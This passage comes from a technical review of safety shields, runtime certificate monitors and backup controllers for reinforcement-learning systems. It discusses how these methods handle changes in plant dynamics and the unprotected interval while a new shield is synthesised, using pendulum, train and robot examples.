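where ε allows for steps on which no safe action is available. Kwon and colleagues state that guaranteeing ε = 0 would require complete knowledge of the dynamics. Even then, their setting of δ = 2% allows two unsafe steps per second at 100 steps per second. That may be acceptable for a robot that brushes against a boundary, but a pendulum only has to fall once.

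The simulated robots were trained with parameter values between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested among more obstacles with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. The full method, which also trains the policy to avoid risky regions, earned high reward with few violations, although only the competing methods received the true parameter values. The full method increased running time by 5% to 45%. The parameters changed only between episodes, so the tests don't show how many unsafe steps follow a change during an episode.

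Another approach is to learn transition probabilities during training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the engineer knows which states can follow each action but not how likely each one is. The software counts the outcomes of actions, estimates a range for each probability and periodically computes a new shield. By default, the shield blocks an action if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps could exceed 5%. If every action is too risky, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

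Only one of the three estimators they test comes with a guarantee from a finite amount of data. At their setting, all its ranges contain the true probabilities with 90% confidence. Their default estimator has no such guarantee. Training isn't safe either, because the agent ignores the shield on 5% of steps and picks a random action. When they limited exploration to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in some environments.

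In a task with a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in about 4% of episodes with the learned shield and 99.2% without a shield. In an aircraft task, it was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes with the shield and 7.3% without. In a third task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, both 100 steps long. Shields with a lookahead of at most 75 steps let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes ended in an unsafe state, compared with none when the lookahead was 100 steps or more.

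Brorholt and colleagues assume a static environment, so their method is unsuitable for detecting a change. Suppose a robot has slipped on 1% of its 10,000 visits to a place, and the floor then changes so that it slips on 20% of visits. After another 100 visits, the overall slip rate is still only 1.2%. An operator who knows about the change could discard the old counts, but the shield would then have to learn again, and its first update comes after 1,000 episodes by default.

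### Checking the certificate just ahead of the system

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a monitor that checks a certificate only where the system might soon go. At each step, the monitor calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within a time limit, given the allowed range of control actions. If that region touches the unsafe set, the monitor checks the certificate's conditions along the reachable part of its boundary. If a condition fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action, such as switching to a backup controller.

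A positive check guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold along the system's path for a stated time h. Each check must look ahead by h plus two observation intervals, because the calculation takes up to one interval and its result must stay valid through the next. The guarantee holds only if every check finishes within one interval.

In a simulated docking manoeuvre between two satellites, the interval was 0.1 seconds, and checks up to 20 seconds ahead took less than 0.016 seconds on average, though a slow individual check could still miss the deadline. One certificate was a neural network that a conventional verifier had run on for two hours without determining whether it was valid. The monitor found violations on 5 of 323 simulated paths when checking 4 seconds ahead, and on 164 when checking 20 seconds ahead.

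The monitor checks the certificate against a reachable region predicted from the system's model. It doesn't check the model against the real plant, so on its own it would miss an unannounced change. Once someone has identified the new dynamics, this kind of check could show within milliseconds whether the old certificate still holds along the system's immediate path, and an engineer could use it while the synthesizer computes a new shield. Henzinger and colleagues caution that a fail-safe may come too late if the system is already close to leaving the safe set.

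### The unprotected interval

Even if a system detects a change immediately, it must still wait for a new shield. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, synthesizing a new shield took between 239 and 581 seconds for the four changes that were timed. An uncontrolled pendulum with its mass at the end of a 1-metre rod, released at rest 20° from upright, exceeds the limit of 90° per second after about 0.4 seconds.

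The old network does not let go of the pendulum, of course, and it often copes with the change. The failure counts from the same experiments, in which each run lasted 50 seconds, give a rough idea of the risk. If failures were spread evenly over time, the risk during the wait would be:

| Change | Synthesis time | Time steps | Chance of failure without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, longer pole | 239 s | 23,900 | 1% |
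| Pendulum, heavier | 581 s | 58,100 | 61% |
| Pendulum, longer | 483 s | 48,300 | 53% |
| Self-driving car, added obstacle | 392 s | 39,200 | 83% |

The true risk may be lower. If failures depend mostly on where a run starts, a pendulum that survives the first few seconds will probably not fail later. The old shield may also prevent some failures.

Faster synthesis would shorten the wait, but it can't keep a system safe if the change makes a violation unavoidable from its current state. The train from earlier, moving at 10 metres per second, needs 50 metres to stop once its braking rate has halved. If it is only 40 metres from its limit, no new invariant can contain its current state. Braking at once still reduces the harm, because the train then passes the limit at 4.5 metres per second, compared with 6.3 if it waits one second before braking.

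The one-variable system shows the range of possibilities. If g rises from 1.1 to 1.7, the old shield may have left the system anywhere in |x| ≤ 2, while the new shield covers only |x| ≤ 1.5:

| State when g changes to 1.7 | What can happen |
|---|---|
| x up to 1.5 | The new shield can take over as soon as it is ready, if x is still in this range |
| x between 1.5 and 1.71 | The new shield does not cover the state, but pushing back at full force brings x into its range |
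| x between 1.71 and 2 | No controller can keep the system safe |

From x = 1.6, the system can reach the new invariant in two steps at full force. From x = 1.8, x passes 3 on the sixth step whatever the controller does.

The system's state also keeps changing while the synthesizer works. The new invariant must contain the state the system is in when synthesis finishes, which is unknown when it starts. The engineer therefore has to give the synthesizer an initial set that covers every state the system might have reached by then, and a larger initial set makes a proof harder to find.

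### Keeping the old shield until a new one fits

Corsi and colleagues also solve the handover problem. Their robot combines stored shields for the fixed obstacles in the square it can see. A shield that ignored everything outside that square could steer the robot to the edge of its view, where the next step might reveal an obstacle too close to avoid.

Corsi and colleagues therefore treat everything outside the square as unsafe. They surround the visible area with an artificial fence, and each shield must be able to keep the robot away from the obstacles and inside the fence forever. The fence is 0.3 units thick. The robot moves at most 0.04 units per step, plus up to 0.01 in each direction from disturbances, so it can't cross the fence in a single step.

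After each step, the software computes a shield for the new view. If that shield covers the robot's current position, it replaces the old one. If not, the old shield stays in use, with its original fence, until a later shield covers the robot's position.

Even a safe move can lead to a new shield that covers no state. For example, the robot may need all the free space in its square field of view to turn around. If it moves one cell to the right and an obstacle comes into view, the new square no longer has enough free space for a turn. The old shield remains safe because the obstacle lies outside the old square, where the robot can still turn around.

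A proof by induction shows that the robot always has a safe action, whatever it sees next. Every action that a shield allows leads to a state where the same shield allows at least one more action. After each step, the new shield provides a safe action if it covers the current state. Otherwise the old shield still provides one, because the obstacles haven't moved and the old shield kept the robot out of any area it hadn't seen.

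The robot makes less progress under this rule because it can't enter a passage unless it could stay safe within the part it sees, even if the rest is clear. For a train that can see 40 metres of track and brake at 1 metre per second squared, the same rule limits the speed to 8.9 metres per second. Corsi and colleagues call their rule conservative and plan to replace it with a more advanced one. They describe the robot's tendency to get stuck as a known problem with shielding. The robot could stop and reverse, so it can stay inside the fence more easily than an aircraft could.

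The rule can also handle slow computation, because each shield works for an unlimited time. If a new shield takes several seconds to compute, the old one can keep the robot safe in the meantime, but the robot has to stay inside the old square.

The rule works because obstacles can appear only in places that the old shield already treated as unsafe, so the old proof allows for them. After a change in the plant, the old shield may no longer be safe to use. At g = 1.5, an engineer could keep using it after correcting its predictions, but at g = 1.7 the old program itself is unsafe, so keeping it until a new shield is ready would not protect the system.

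### Stopping to wait

If a moving system can reach a safe standstill, it can wait there for as long as synthesis takes, but it must determine how long it can delay stopping. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews a method called gatekeeper, which calculates how long the normal controller can continue before a backup controller must take over.

For a train 60 metres from its limit and moving steadily at 10 metres per second, that time is 3.5 seconds if it can brake at 2 metres per second squared, but only 1 second if wet rails reduce the braking rate to 1 metre per second squared. A train that used the first figure on wet rails would start braking 2.5 seconds too late. *Physical AI* similarly says that the guarantees of backup controllers hold for a specific model, and that the switching deadline must be based on the states the system can reach and what the backup can do. The deadline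 therefore has to assume the weakest braking the train might encounter, even before anyone has noticed that the rails are wet.

If the change affects only one known region, VeRecycle can provide a guarantee that covers the wait, because it requires knowing where the dynamics have changed but not how. The region doesn't have to be a physical place. For example, Lutz and colleagues mention unexplained behaviour that occurs only within a certain range of speeds. They note that the result remains useful even when an operator can later obtain a new model and train a new certificate.

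Not every system can stop. A train can stand on the track for ten minutes, and a quadcopter can land if there is somewhere to land, but an inverted pendulum stays upright only if the motor corrects it continually. It therefore needs a program already proved safe for the changed plant. Such a program, like u = −1.2x in the one-variable system, has the narrower invariant that comes with a large robustness margin, and the operator would have to keep the system inside that invariant even when nothing changes.
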